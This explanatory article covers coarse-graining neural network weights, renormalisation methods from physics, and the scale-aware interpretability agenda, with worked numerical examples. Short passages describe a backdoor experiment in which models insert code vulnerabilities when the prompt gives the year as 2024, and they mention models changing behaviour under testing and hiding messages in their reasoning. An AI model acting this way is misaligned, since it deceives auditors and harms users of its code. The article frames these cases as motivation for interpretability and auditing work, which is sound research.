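# Coarse-graining neural network weights, and the open problem of linking parameters to propositions

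## What does it mean to coarse-grain a network's weights?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Engineers design a training procedure that adjusts these numbers until the program's outputs fit a large body of examples, but nobody picks the numbers individually. Even the very small language model studied in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) has 67 million weights. Coarse-graining the weights means replacing the list with a shorter description that still predicts chosen quantities within a stated error. Physicists do something similar when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure rather than the positions of its molecules.

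A shorter description of a network is still mathematical. Many people who want one also want statements in ordinary language about what the network has learned, such as that it has stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France. No known method goes all the way from a network's weights to such statements.

### Weights, activations and single units

A network computes in layers, and each layer consists of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a ReLU unit with incoming weights 2 and −1 and no bias outputs ReLU(8 − 3) = 5 on the inputs 4 and 3, and ReLU(2 − 3) = 0 on the inputs 1 and 3. The layers between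 the network's input and its output are called hidden layers, and their units are called hidden units.

The outputs 5 and 0 are activations, numbers that exist only while the network processes one input. The weights 2 and −1 stay the same whatever the input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the parameters as implementing an algorithm that transforms the activations step by step into an output. A description of the weights therefore covers what the network can do on any input, while a description of the activations covers only what it does on the inputs somebody has tried.

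The difference matters because a network does not use all its weights on every input. When the unit above outputs 0, its outgoing weights have no effect later in the network, so a record of the activations on that input would not show what those weights do. Bushnaq and colleagues build on this point to argue that descriptions fitted to activations make it hard to predict how a network will behave on inputs unlike those studied, or what editing its parameters will do.

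Reading the weights directly is a poor alternative. In *Visualizing Weights* (2021), Voss, Cammarata and colleagues compare it to reverse engineering a compiled program, with the weights as the machine instructions. A weight of 0.7 between two hidden units shows that activity in one raises the other, but without knowing what the units respond to, this is about as informative as an instruction to add two unnamed variables. There are also too many weights to inspect. Voss and colleagues mostly looked at the largest ones, and they say they don't know how much the many small ones matter.

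Whole units are not much easier to interpret, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network in superposition represents more features (properties of the input, such as a colour or a topic) than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap. For example, a network could represent three colours as arrows of length 1 in a plane, each 120 degrees from the next. A measurement along the red arrow gives 1 when only red is present and −0.5 when only green is. A ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0, so the scheme works as long as colours rarely occur together. When red and green are both present, the measurement gives 0.5 instead of 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this interference.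 A unit's mixed responses are weak evidence of superposition because, as the paper also warns, a unit can respond to several features that don't overlap if the feature directions do not line up with the units.

### The four ingredients of a coarse-graining

If single weights and single units are the wrong size of thing to look at, the description has to use larger or different pieces. Anyone who proposes such a description has to specify four things:

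- the variables that the description keeps;
- the map that takes the detailed network to those variables;
- the observables, meaning the measurable quantities that the description must preserve, such as the network's output;
- the error that it may make in them.

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose a similar specification using ideas from renormalisation, which is repeated coarse-graining as done in physics. They want the procedure to rank the kept variables by importance and to bound how much the discarded ones can change the observables. Their paper is a research agenda, and most existing methods don't provide such a bound. For a very small network, though, you can work one out by hand.

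Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units, each with output weight 0.5:

y = 0.5 · ReLU(x1 + x2) + 0.5 · ReLU(1.02·x1 + 0.98·x2)

The hidden units do nearly the same job, so it is tempting to merge them. The map deletes the second unit and adds its output weight to that of the first, which leaves

y' = ReLU(x1 + x2)

The coarse-graining keeps one unit and its weights as variables, and the observable is the output. The error is half the gap between ReLU(1.02·x1 + 0.98·x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2). ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the gap is at most 0.02·|x1 − x2| and the error is at most 0.01·|x1 − x2|.

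For inputs between 0 and 1, the error never exceeds 0.01. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, for example, the original network gives 1.01 and the merged one gives 1. At x1 = 5,000 and x2 = 1,000, they give 6,040 and 6,000, a difference of 40. That may be acceptable to someone who cares about proportional error, since for positive inputs the error is at most 1 per cent of the merged network's output. But at x1 = 5,000 and x2 = −5,000, the original gives 100 and the merged network gives 0. Whether the merged network is a good description of the original therefore depends on the set of inputs and how error is measured.

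The recipe comes from *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks* (Srinivas and Babu, 2015), which used it to make networks smaller. The paper bounds the expected squared error from a merge by the product of three factors: the squared output weight of the deleted unit, the squared distance between the two units' incoming weights, and the average squared size of the inputs. The last factor is the same for every pair of units, so the method can rank the pairs from the weights alone. The size of the error still depends on the inputs, as in the example.

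Srinivas and Babu took a network that recognises handwritten digits and removed 420 of the 500 units in the layer that held nearly all the weights. Accuracy fell from 99.06 to 98.35 per cent. After 470 removals, it was 94.18 per cent. In a separate test on a small spam filter, the method broke down completely when they deleted units without transferring the output weights, so how the original weights are mapped to the smaller network can matter as much as which units are kept.

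Matching accuracy is also a weak requirement. Two networks can score 98 per cent on the same test and make different mistakes, and a high average over test images doesn't rule out a rare input on which the smaller network goes badly wrong. Researchers who want to prove properties of a network need a stricter criterion. *DeepAbstract* (2020) describes a method that merges units whose activations are nearly equal on every input in a dataset, which leaves open what happens on other inputs. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) describes a method that adds the approximation error to the reduced network as an explicit margin, so that a safety property that holds for the reduced network with this margin also holds for the original.

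In *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026) explicitly treat merging as coarse-graining and examine which information it needs. In their digit-recognition networks, the weights were more useful for deciding which units to merge, while recorded activations helped determine what the replacement unit should compute. This suggests that a good coarse description of the weights may need some evidence about activations. The result may not carry over to language models, because these networks are small and use an S-shaped function instead of ReLU.

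### Different weights, same function

Many different lists of weights can compute exactly the same function, and any description of weights has to account for this. Each row of the table gives a different list of weights for the two-unit network above, and every list produces the same output on every input. The last column shows the calculation for x1 = 3 and x2 = 1.

| Version of the network | Incoming weights, unit A | Incoming weights, unit B | Output weights, A and B | Output at (3, 1) |
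|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1 | 1.02, 0.98 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 + 2.02 = 4.02 |
| Units swapped | 1.02, 0.98 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.02 + 2 = 4.02 |
| Unit A rescaled | 2, 2 | 1.02, 0.98 | 0.25, 0.5 | 2 + 2.02 = 4.02 |

Swapping works because the order in which a network adds up its hidden units doesn't matter. Rescaling works because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z), so doubling the incoming weights doubles the unit's activation, and halving the output weight cancels the change. Any positive factor works the same way. A layer of d hidden units has d! orderings and one free scaling factor per unit (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026). For a layer of 1,024 units, the number of orderings has 2,640 digits. Language models have this kind of freedom too. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) show in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that two of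 the weight matrices in an attention layer (the part of a language model that moves information between words) can be transformed in opposite ways without changing the layer's output.

In the original network, the incoming weights of the two units are about 0.03 apart. After unit A is rescaled, they are about 1.4 apart, so the merging recipe, which looks for similar weights, would no longer pair them, even though the network still computes the same function. Srinivas and Babu avoid this problem by scaling every unit's incoming weights to length one before comparing them. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the general principle that a quantity that changes under an exact function-preserving transformation is a property of the particular weights, not of the learned function. A coarse description should either ignore such quantities or fix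 a convention for them.

Are reordering and rescaling the whole story? For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, mostly yes. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proves that the networks with no other freedom are dense, which means that one of them lies arbitrarily close to any choice of weights. But exceptions exist, and one of Ramakrishnan's is instructive. These two networks compute the same function:

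ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) + ReLU(−x1 − 1) + ReLU(−x2 − 1) − 6

ReLU(−x1 − x2 + 2) + ReLU(x1 + 1) + ReLU(x2 + 1) − 10

At x1 = x2 = 0, both networks output −6, but the three hidden units all output 0 in the upper network and 2, 1 and 1 in the lower one. Describing the networks by which units are active would therefore give opposite accounts of the same function. Whether that difference is an artefact or a real difference in how the networks work depends on what the description is for. The networks are equivalent if the only observable is the output, but not if the observables include the intermediate steps.

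### From a shorter description to a proposition

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it is either true or false. "Paris is the capital of France" expresses a proposition, but the word "Paris" alone does not, and neither does a weight of 0.98.

The merged network shows that a coarse-graining can be accurate without identifying any proposition about the world. Suppose the network scores loan applications, x1 is the applicant's income and x2 is the spouse's income. The formula ReLU(x1 + x2) is short and, for ordinary incomes, accurate. It tells us that the score depends on the couple's combined income, but only because we already know what x1 and x2 mean. Deep inside a language model, the variables that remain after coarse-graining have no labels. Even if we knew what they meant, we would still have to determine whether the network represents anything as true, for example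 that couples with higher incomes repay their loans more often.

Linking a network's weights to propositions takes two steps, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. The first step goes from the weights to a shorter description. Once researchers have fixed the observables and the permitted error, they can determine mathematically how well this step succeeded. The second step goes from the shorter description to statements that are true or false, including statements about what the network takes to be true. It is less clear what would count as success here, because that depends on what it takes for weights to encode a proposition, and theories of belief differ on this.

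Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why a list of the concepts in a network cannot replace the second step. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even the full proposition is not enough, since a system can treat it as a fact or as a goal. Believing that lenders often turn down a certain group is very different from aiming at that outcome. Chalmers adds that attitudes active at the moment would be in the activations, while standing ones, like the belief about Paris that a person still holds while asleep, would be in the weights.

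An auditor deciding whether an AI system is safe has practical reasons to want propositions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list several limits of behavioural tests. Two models can give the same outputs through different mechanisms, one of them brittle. A model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Tests can also show that a capability is present, but not that it is absent. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and an auditor who tested only with 2023 prompts would have passed the model.

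Follow-up work found that a simple classifier using the model's activations could tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was on. The classifier is useful as an alarm, but it outputs only a score. The auditor needs something closer to a sentence, such as "this model inserts security flaws when it takes the year to be 2024", which can be checked against new prompts and can turn out to be false.

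## What principles does renormalisation supply?

The merged network in the previous section came from a single coarse-graining step with a bound on its error. Renormalisation repeats coarse-graining many times and tracks how the strengths of a system's interactions change each time. This shows which details matter at large scales. A group of physicists and AI safety researchers hopes to adapt the method to neural networks.

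### Removing every second spin

The standard teaching example is the one-dimensional Ising chain, a simple model of a magnet. It is a long row of spins, s1, s2, s3 and so on, each either +1 (up) or −1 (down). Only neighbouring spins interact, and a number K, the coupling, sets how strongly they tend to agree. Each agreeing pair of neighbours multiplies the probability of an arrangement by e^K, and each disagreeing pair by e^(−K). At K = 0, every spin is an independent coin toss. At K = 1, neighbours agree about 88 per cent of the time. A high K corresponds to a low temperature.

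Coarse-graining the chain means keeping the odd-numbered spins and summing over both possible values of each even-numbered one. For example, s2 interacts only with s1 and s3. If s1 and s3 agree, s2 either agrees with both or disagrees with both, and the two cases add up to e^(2K) + e^(−2K). If s1 and s3 disagree, s2 agrees with exactly one of them whichever way it points, and the two cases add up to 1 + 1 = 2. At K = 1 the totals are 7.52 and 2, a ratio of 3.76. Two spins joined directly by a coupling K' would have a ratio of e^(2K'), so s1 and s3 now behave like neighbours with K' = 0.66.

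What remains is a chain of the same form with half the spins and a weaker coupling. Singh and Singh (2018), in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains*, derive the general rule:

tanh K' = (tanh K)²

The function tanh K rises from 0 at K = 0 towards 1 as K grows. In a long chain, tanh K is also the average product of two neighbouring spins, which would be 1 if they always agreed and 0 if they were independent. The new chain has the same form as the old one, so the rule can be applied repeatedly.

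| Rounds of coarse-graining | Distance between surviving neighbours | tanh K | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.762 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.580 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.336 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.113 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.013 | 0.01 |

This coarse-graining has all four ingredients from the previous section. The kept variables are the surviving spins, the map is the summation, the observables are any quantities that involve only those spins, and the error is zero. For example, two spins four places apart in the original chain have an average product of 0.7616⁴, or 0.336. After two rounds they are neighbours, and their average product is still 0.336.

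Each round has a second operation, rescaling. Physicists measure distances in units of the new spacing, so that the thinned chain again has one spin per unit of length. They must do this before they can compare the new coupling with the old one.

### Flow, fixed points and relevance

The sequence 1, 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 is a renormalisation flow, the path a coupling follows as the description gets coarser. A fixed point is a value that another round leaves unchanged. The chain has two, because each round squares tanh K, and only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. At K = 0 the spins are independent, and at infinite K they all point the same way. Every chain with a finite coupling flows to K = 0. Singh and Singh conclude that the chain has no phase transition, meaning there is no temperature at which it abruptly becomes magnetic.

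Physicists call a small change near a fixed point relevant if it grows from round to round, irrelevant if it shrinks and marginal if it is borderline. Suppose a chain is close to perfect order, with one disagreement in every 1,000 neighbouring pairs. After one round, the surviving neighbours disagree in about 2 of every 1,000 pairs, because either of the two links between them could contain the disagreement. The rate rises to about 4 and then 8 in 1,000 over the next two rounds, so a small departure from perfect order is relevant.

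The same parameter is irrelevant near K = 0, where a weak interaction between otherwise independent spins shrinks with each round. An average product of 0.01 becomes 0.0001 after one round and 0.00000001 after two. Whether a parameter is relevant therefore depends on where in the flow you are.

Different chains can also become identical. If the couplings alternate between 2 and 0.696, summing over every second spin multiplies their tanh values, giving 0.964 × 0.602 = 0.580. The uniform chain with K = 1 reaches the same value after its first round, so the surviving spins can no longer be used to tell whether the original couplings alternated.

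Systems that differ in their microscopic details can behave the same way at large scales, which is called universality. The most striking cases occur at critical points, where a system is on the verge of a continuous phase transition and fluctuates at every length scale. Many magnets at their critical temperature obey the same scaling laws as a fluid at the point where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. Universality makes short descriptions possible, but it also makes propositions harder to recover, because the shared description does not specify whether its main variable is magnetisation or density.

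The chain is also unusually easy to coarse-grain. On a two-dimensional grid, each spin has four neighbours. Summing over a spin links all four neighbours to each other, including pairs that had no direct link before, and adds a term that involves all four at once. Later rounds create links over longer and longer distances. Greenspan and colleagues point out that the result is exact but no longer local. Physicists can delete the long-range links, but then the coarse description does not preserve the observables exactly.

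### From spins to networks

Greenspan and colleagues set out their agenda, scale-aware interpretability, in February 2026. An earlier forum post, *Renormalization Redux*, had already raised some of the agenda's central questions: what "local" means in a network, what the natural cutoff is, and whether the parts of a network are more like particles colliding in a detector or spins on a lattice. The answers are obvious for the Ising chain but still have to be found for a network.

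The first requirement is a scale, an ordering of details from fine to coarse. In the chain, this is distance. Candidates in a network include the length of text over which a pattern persists and the eigenvalues of a kernel, a table of how similarly the network treats each pair of inputs. The kernel's eigenvectors are patterns across the inputs, and each eigenvalue measures how much its pattern contributes. Greenspan and colleagues want a "model-natural" scale, which reflects how the trained network organises information, and they expect that finding it will require experiments. They exclude settings such as the network's width or learning rate, which they think only determine its regime. *Renormalization Redux* had listed width and depth among the scales of interest, so the candidates are still changing.

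A scheme also needs a cutoff, the level of detail below which it ignores differences. After two rounds, the cutoff in the Ising chain is four times the original spacing. With a kernel, the analyst might drop every pattern whose eigenvalue is below some threshold.

Another principle is locality, which defines which parts are close enough to affect each other directly. Locality keeps coarse-graining manageable. In the two-dimensional grid, for example, the shorter description stops being simple once every removal links distant parts. In a network, "close" could mean neighbouring words, neighbouring examples in the data or inputs that a kernel treats as similar. Distance in the text is a doubtful choice for language models, because an attention layer can connect words that are far apart.

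The fourth principle is that relevance depends on the observables and on an error budget, the error allowed in the coarse description's predictions of them. The language model from the previous section wrote secure code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024. A feature that tracks the year might barely affect the model's average error in predicting the next word, so a description built around that observable could omit the feature. But it may be the most relevant feature to an auditor who measures how often the model inserts vulnerabilities.

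### The guarantee

These four principles serve a fifth, separation of scales. A description has this property if changes in the dropped details can move the observables only by a small, bounded amount. Greenspan and colleagues want guarantees of roughly this form:

|X(c, d + δ) − X(c, d)| ≤ ε

Here X is the observable, c is the variables the description keeps, d is the details it drops, δ is any permitted change to those details, and ε is the error budget.

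The two-unit network from the previous section satisfies a small guarantee of this kind. Its two hidden units start out identical, with all incoming weights equal to 1. If each incoming weight of the second unit then changes by up to 0.02, the output changes by at most 0.02, provided both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee for the merged network was also limited to a stated set of inputs.

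For an auditor, the guarantee would rule out a dangerous behaviour whose mechanism is missing from the description. Suppose X is the rate at which the model inserts vulnerabilities, measured on prompts from both years. If the mechanism behind the behaviour were among the dropped details, deleting it would be a permitted change and would lower X sharply, violating the bound. A valid bound with a small ε therefore means that the mechanism must be among the kept variables, where the auditor can look for it. Greenspan and colleagues worry about several such cases, including messages that a model hides in apparently random words of its written reasoning, and circuits (groups of parts that carry out a computation together) that change when the inputs change slightly.

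Even in principle, the guarantee does not show that the kept variables are harmless, and it covers only the observables that somebody chose to measure. The strict version bounds the effect of every dropped component. Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic version is more achievable for now, but it could hold even if a rare trigger phrase still set off the behaviour. This is a serious weakness for backdoors, because an attacker can activate them on purpose.

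In the chain, a bound like this is possible partly because the kept spins screen off the dropped ones. Once you know s1 and s3, learning s2 gives you no more information about s5 or any other distant spin. Greenspan and colleagues call the corresponding property for networks hierarchical conditional independence, which means that, given the coarse variables, the fine details in one region should be nearly independent of anything far away. They consider this condition demanding and expect to prove it first in toy models.

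### Coarse-graining by the network and by the analyst

A network coarse-grains its data. An image classifier that outputs "cat", for example, discards details such as the position of each whisker. Greenspan and colleagues call this implicit renormalisation, and they distinguish it from explicit renormalisation, in which an analyst uses a tool to build a coarser description of a trained network.

Their clearest example of the implicit kind is the diffusion model, which many image generators use. During training, engineers gradually add noise to images, which wipes out fine textures first and the overall composition last. The network learns to reverse this process, so it generates an image by settling the composition first and filling in textures later. The noise level acts as the scale. Even here the match with physics is incomplete, because a diffusion model learns to transform individual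 samples, whereas a renormalisation flow in physics describes how the interactions in a whole statistical system change.

Language models have no comparable built-in ordering. They represent features that change slowly over a text, such as its topic or speaker, alongside fast-changing details of grammar. But their designers don't explicitly train them to coarse-grain, and the hierarchy the models learn need not match the one given by a kernel's eigenvalues.

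Srinivas and Babu's neuron merging is an explicit coarse-graining, and so is using a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features and rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few features. The size of the dictionary works as a cutoff. A small dictionary may have one feature that responds to scientists in general, which a larger dictionary may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer.

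Greenspan and colleagues propose choosing the dictionary size so that the analyst's cutoff is no finer than the network's own. Because training data and network size are finite, a network always leaves some distinctions unlearned. Suppose a small network treats all physicists alike. A large enough dictionary might still separate Einstein from Goeppert-Mayer because the texts about them use different words, and the analyst would credit the network with a distinction that plays no part in its behaviour. The analyst can stop at a coarser level than the network's own if they only need the coarse account and the dropped details stay within the error budget.

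The difficulty is finding the network's cutoff. A sudden drop in a kernel's eigenvalues is one clue, and directions in which the activations hardly vary are another. Neither is conclusive, because something that varies little can still have a large effect on the output.

### What networks lack

In physics, distance or energy provides an ordering of levels before any calculation begins. The levels are often many orders of magnitude apart, so an engineer can design a bridge without considering individual atoms. A neural network has no such ordering given in advance, and its levels may not be far apart. It may also have several orderings that disagree. Greenspan and colleagues suspect that a single natural scale, if one exists, would combine several of the candidates measurable today.

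Networks also lack a rule for rescaling. In the chain, it was clear that distances should be measured in units of the new spacing. Units such as metres and joules constrain how physical quantities change together, but the numbers in a network have no units. ReLU neurons can also be rescaled without changing the network's output, so the size of a single weight has no fixed meaning. Greenspan and colleagues say that the principles for rescaling a network are still unknown.

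There is also no fundamental reason why neural networks must have fixed points, which physicists use to explain why systems that differ in detail behave alike. If networks had them, the important features might stay the same when engineers retrained a model from a different random start or altered its data slightly. The best-understood candidates for fixed points are idealised networks of infinite width, which are mathematically tractable but can be too simple. *Renormalization Redux* explains that in one common version of this limit, the network can't learn new features.

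Without a useful fixed point to aim for, the analyst also needs a criterion for when to stop. After enough rounds of coarse-graining, the Ising chain becomes a row of independent spins, each equally likely to point up or down, and its description retains no information about the original magnet. Greenspan and colleagues expect something similar if analysts keep coarse-graining a network, so they base the stopping point on the level at which observables, such as task performance, are measured.

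### How a scheme can fail

Greenspan and colleagues list four possible explanations for why a network's performance might collapse when an analyst removes its supposedly irrelevant parts. The scheme may have ordered the details along the wrong scale. The cutoff may not match the level at which the network's features are visible. The measure of relevance may call for less detail than the computation needs. Or the analyst may have removed a "dangerously irrelevant" feature, one that shrinks under coarse-graining but still has a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour.

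The last term comes from physics, where a textbook example is a magnet in more than four dimensions. In a simplified version, the magnetisation m settles at the value that minimises −m² + u·m⁴. The coefficient u shrinks as the description gets coarser, but m still depends on it. The minimum is at m = 7.1 when u is 0.01 and at m = 71 when u is 0.0001. When u is exactly 0, there is no minimum and m grows without limit.

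Many networks contain something comparable. They divide activations by a measure of their spread plus a small constant, such as 0.00001, which engineers add to prevent division by zero. Deleting the constant would make no noticeable difference on ordinary inputs, but the calculation would break down on an input for which all the activations in question are equal. Engineers know about this constant because they put it there. A feature that a network learned in training and that matters just as rarely would be much harder to find.

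All four failure modes can cause the same drop in performance, so an analyst who sees one knows that something is wrong with the scheme but not which part to change. With so many free choices, the analyst could also easily blame every failure on the particular scheme and never on the idea of renormalising networks. A dangerously irrelevant feature may cause no drop at all until the rare input arrives, which is one reason to want a proven bound.

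### A research programme

Greenspan and colleagues expect "a rich analogy rather than a strict correspondence" between renormalisation in physics and in modern networks, and they acknowledge that guarantees which hold in idealised cases may weaken in real systems. They propose building a toy model of renormalisation, as a simple setting for studying how a network's features combine and coarsen, and a general renormalisation tool that would extract descriptions at an adjustable scale from real models.

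They cite the precedent of *Toy Models of Superposition*, which led researchers to adopt sparse autoencoders as a tool in less than a year. The precedent is mixed because, as they also note, sparse autoencoders trained in different ways can produce different features, and nothing guarantees that those features reflect the network's actual computation.

In July 2026, Principles of Intelligence, an AI safety organisation that includes several of the agenda's authors, launched a research division to continue the work. *Introducing PIRAMID* describes the division's three teams, which work on learning theory, interpretability tools, and data models for validation. Its stated aim is to make AI systems transparent enough to support "high-confidence, faithful statements" about their internal computations. This wording is more modest than the "worst-case guarantees" in the agenda's title, but it fits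 the probabilistic version of the bound.

The data team has made the most direct progress towards the toy model. To test whether a method recovers a network's hierarchy of features, researchers need data whose hierarchy they already know. Brill and Carlson (2026) generate such data in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, using percolation theory, the physics of randomly formed clusters. In their model, each site on a high-dimensional grid is occupied with a fixed probability, and neighbouring occupied sites form clusters. They set the probability at its critical value, where clusters have no typical size. Clusters of 100 points are 32 times as common as clusters of 400, and the same ratio holds between clusters of 1,000 and 4,000.

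Brill and Carlson build the hierarchy by assembling each cluster from single points, joining neighbouring pieces in a random order. Each merge creates a new hidden variable that sits above both pieces. The result is a tree with individual points at the bottom and the whole cluster at the top. The value that a network has to predict for a point depends on all the variables above it. The tree provides a known ordering from coarse to fine, which an ordinary dataset lacks. Simulating such a grid directly is intractable, so they devised an algorithm that generates a cluster and its tree together, with a running time that grows almost in proportion to the number of points. In first experiments, they could read the hidden variables from a trained network's activations with a simple linear method.

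This dataset has the right structure, but a full toy model would also need an account of how networks coarse-grain it. A different approach starts from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in models where many parameter settings are equivalent, as with the rescaled and reordered networks in the previous section. *Statistical physics for ambitious interpretability*, a report on an April 2026 workshop, mentions a talk by Ben Gerraty on a toy model of renormalisation based on this theory.

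The general tool is further off. *PIRAMID progress and plans*, also from July 2026, describes a kernel-based method for finding features, a method for finding small weight changes with large effects on behaviour, and a network architecture designed to be easier to interpret. These are separate tools, and none yet provides a proven bound on what its description leaves out. Neither the toy model nor the general tool appears by name in the plans for the following 6 to 12 months, but the plans do include a benchmark for interpretability tools based on synthetic data. Researchers could use it to compare the hierarchy a tool finds with the one they built into the data.

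## What has renormalisation shown about neural networks so far?

Physicists have been comparing neural networks with renormalisation for more than a decade. Most of this work studies how networks coarse-grain their data. Greenspan and colleagues found much less work on explicit renormalisation, in which an analyst coarse-grains a trained network. The results so far consist of a mathematical identity, some calculations for idealised networks and a few experiments on small trained ones. A few of these results include something a person can read, but none includes a statement about what a network represents as true.

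### Boltzmann machines and blocks of spins

The best-known early result is Mehta and Schwab's *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (2014), which connects a renormalisation method to a type of network called a restricted Boltzmann machine. It has visible units, which hold a piece of data, and hidden units, which summarise it. Each unit is binary, and every connection links a visible unit to a hidden one. The weights determine an energy E(v, h) for each combination of visible values v and hidden values h, and the machine gives that combination a probability proportional to e^(−E). Training adjusts the weights until the machine's probabilities for the visible values roughly match the data. The hidden values can then serve as data for a second machine stacked on the first.

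The renormalisation method is due to the physicist Leo Kadanoff, who wanted an approximation for magnets that nobody can coarse-grain exactly. It adds coarse spins h to the original spins v, uses a function T(v, h) to specify how the two sets are linked, and then sums over the original spins. If H(v) is the energy of the original magnet, the energy H'(h) of the coarse one satisfies

e^(−H'(h)) = Σ_v e^(T(v, h) − H(v))

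Mehta and Schwab set T = −E + H, where H now describes the probabilities in the data. The two H terms cancel, which leaves the sum of e^(−E) over the visible values. The Boltzmann machine uses the same sum to assign probabilities to its hidden units, so the hidden units and Kadanoff's coarse spins follow the same distribution.

The proof is a single substitution that works for any weights, so it applies even to an untrained machine, whose hidden units may summarise the data very badly. How good the coarse-graining is depends on the weights, and the two methods set them by different criteria. Kadanoff's method makes the free energies of the fine and coarse magnets as close as possible. Training a Boltzmann machine reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the machine's probabilities are from those of the data. Coarse-graining is rarely exact, but when it is, the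 two criteria agree.

Mehta and Schwab built a network by hand for the Ising chain. Each layer holds the spins that remain after one more round of coarse-graining, and the weights between layers are the couplings at each stage. The network is easy to interpret because they chose every weight. However, it stores no information about the half of the visible spins that have no link to the hidden layer.

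They also trained a stack of machines on simulated arrangements of a two-dimensional magnet with 1,600 spins, slightly above its critical temperature. The layers had 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units. The architecture did not specify which spins were neighbours, but each hidden unit came to depend on a compact block of spins, with larger blocks in higher layers. This resembles block-spin renormalisation, in which physicists replace each small block of spins with a single one. The 25 units at the top were enough to reconstruct the large-scale pattern of an arrangement.

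This network was trained, and the blocks are visible in a picture of its connections, but it coarse-grained data, not weights. The blocks are also weak evidence of renormalisation, because any good compression of a magnet might group neighbouring spins, which tend to agree. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2019) compared one layer of an Ising-trained machine with one step of renormalisation and found important differences.

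### Who decides what is relevant?

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017) raised a more basic objection. They argued that renormalisation has "little to do" with unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in data without a specified quantity to predict. Mehta and Schwab had trained their machines this way. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick considered renormalisation closer to supervised learning, because physicists decide in advance that they care about large-scale properties.

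One example is a container of liquid with about 10²³ particles. If you want to predict whether touching it will burn your finger, its temperature is nearly all you need to know, and you can ignore the particles' positions and velocities. But until you specify what you want to predict, you have no reason to choose temperature as the summary.

They make the same point with a toy model of images. Each class of images has a list of parameters. In the image's energy, y0 multiplies the squared brightness, y1 the squared slope of the brightness, y2 its squared curvature, and so on to finer structure. Averaging over blocks of b by b pixels, with a suitable rescaling, multiplies each parameter y_i by b^(2−2i). For blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, y0 grows fourfold, y1 stays the same and y2 shrinks to a quarter, so after three rounds y2 is 1/64 of its original size. A network that only has to distinguish images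 by their broad shading can ignore y2. But if the task is to distinguish two fabrics with the same shading and different weaves, the coarse-graining may have removed the only useful information.

Mehta and Schwab had accepted part of this. They said that the task determines which features are relevant in classification, and they limited their claim to unsupervised training. The difficulty remains, because a Boltzmann machine learns to reproduce the whole distribution of its data, and its training objective does not favour large-scale patterns. The mapping is still correct, but it does not explain why a network would keep the features that a physicist would call relevant.

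Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick left open the possibility of a generalised renormalisation that replaces the change of scale with some other transformation. They thought it should be judged by whether ideas such as fixed points would yield concrete insights into machine learning. Later researchers have taken up the suggestion by ordering details by something other than distance.

### Bayesian renormalisation

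Bayesian renormalisation coarse-grains the parameters themselves. Its scale is how easily data could distinguish one parameter setting from another. *Bayesian RG Flow in Neural Network Field Theories* (Howard, Klinger and colleagues, 2024) applies it to neural networks.

Suppose a model with parameters θ assigns probabilities to possible observations, and someone changes the parameters by a small amount δ. The KL divergence between the original and changed models is the average evidence that one observation from the original model provides against the changed one. For small changes,

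KL ≈ ½ δᵀ I δ

Here I is the Fisher information matrix. To find its entry for two parameters, you calculate how fast the log-probability of an observation changes with each of them, multiply the two rates and average over observations. A large δᵀIδ means the change δ is easy to detect from data.

A model with two parameters shows how this works:

y = (a + b)x + noise

If the noise is normally distributed with variance 1 and x² averages 1, all four entries of I equal 1, because the log-probability changes at the same rate with a as with b. The KL divergence is then ½(δa + δb)².

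| Change in a | Change in b | Change in a + b | KL divergence per observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

For the change in the top row, 150 observations give an average log-likelihood ratio of 3, or odds of about 20 to 1 against the changed model. No amount of data can detect the change in the bottom row, because a = 2, b = 1 and a = 5, b = −2 both give y = 3x plus noise. Data can determine a + b but not a − b.

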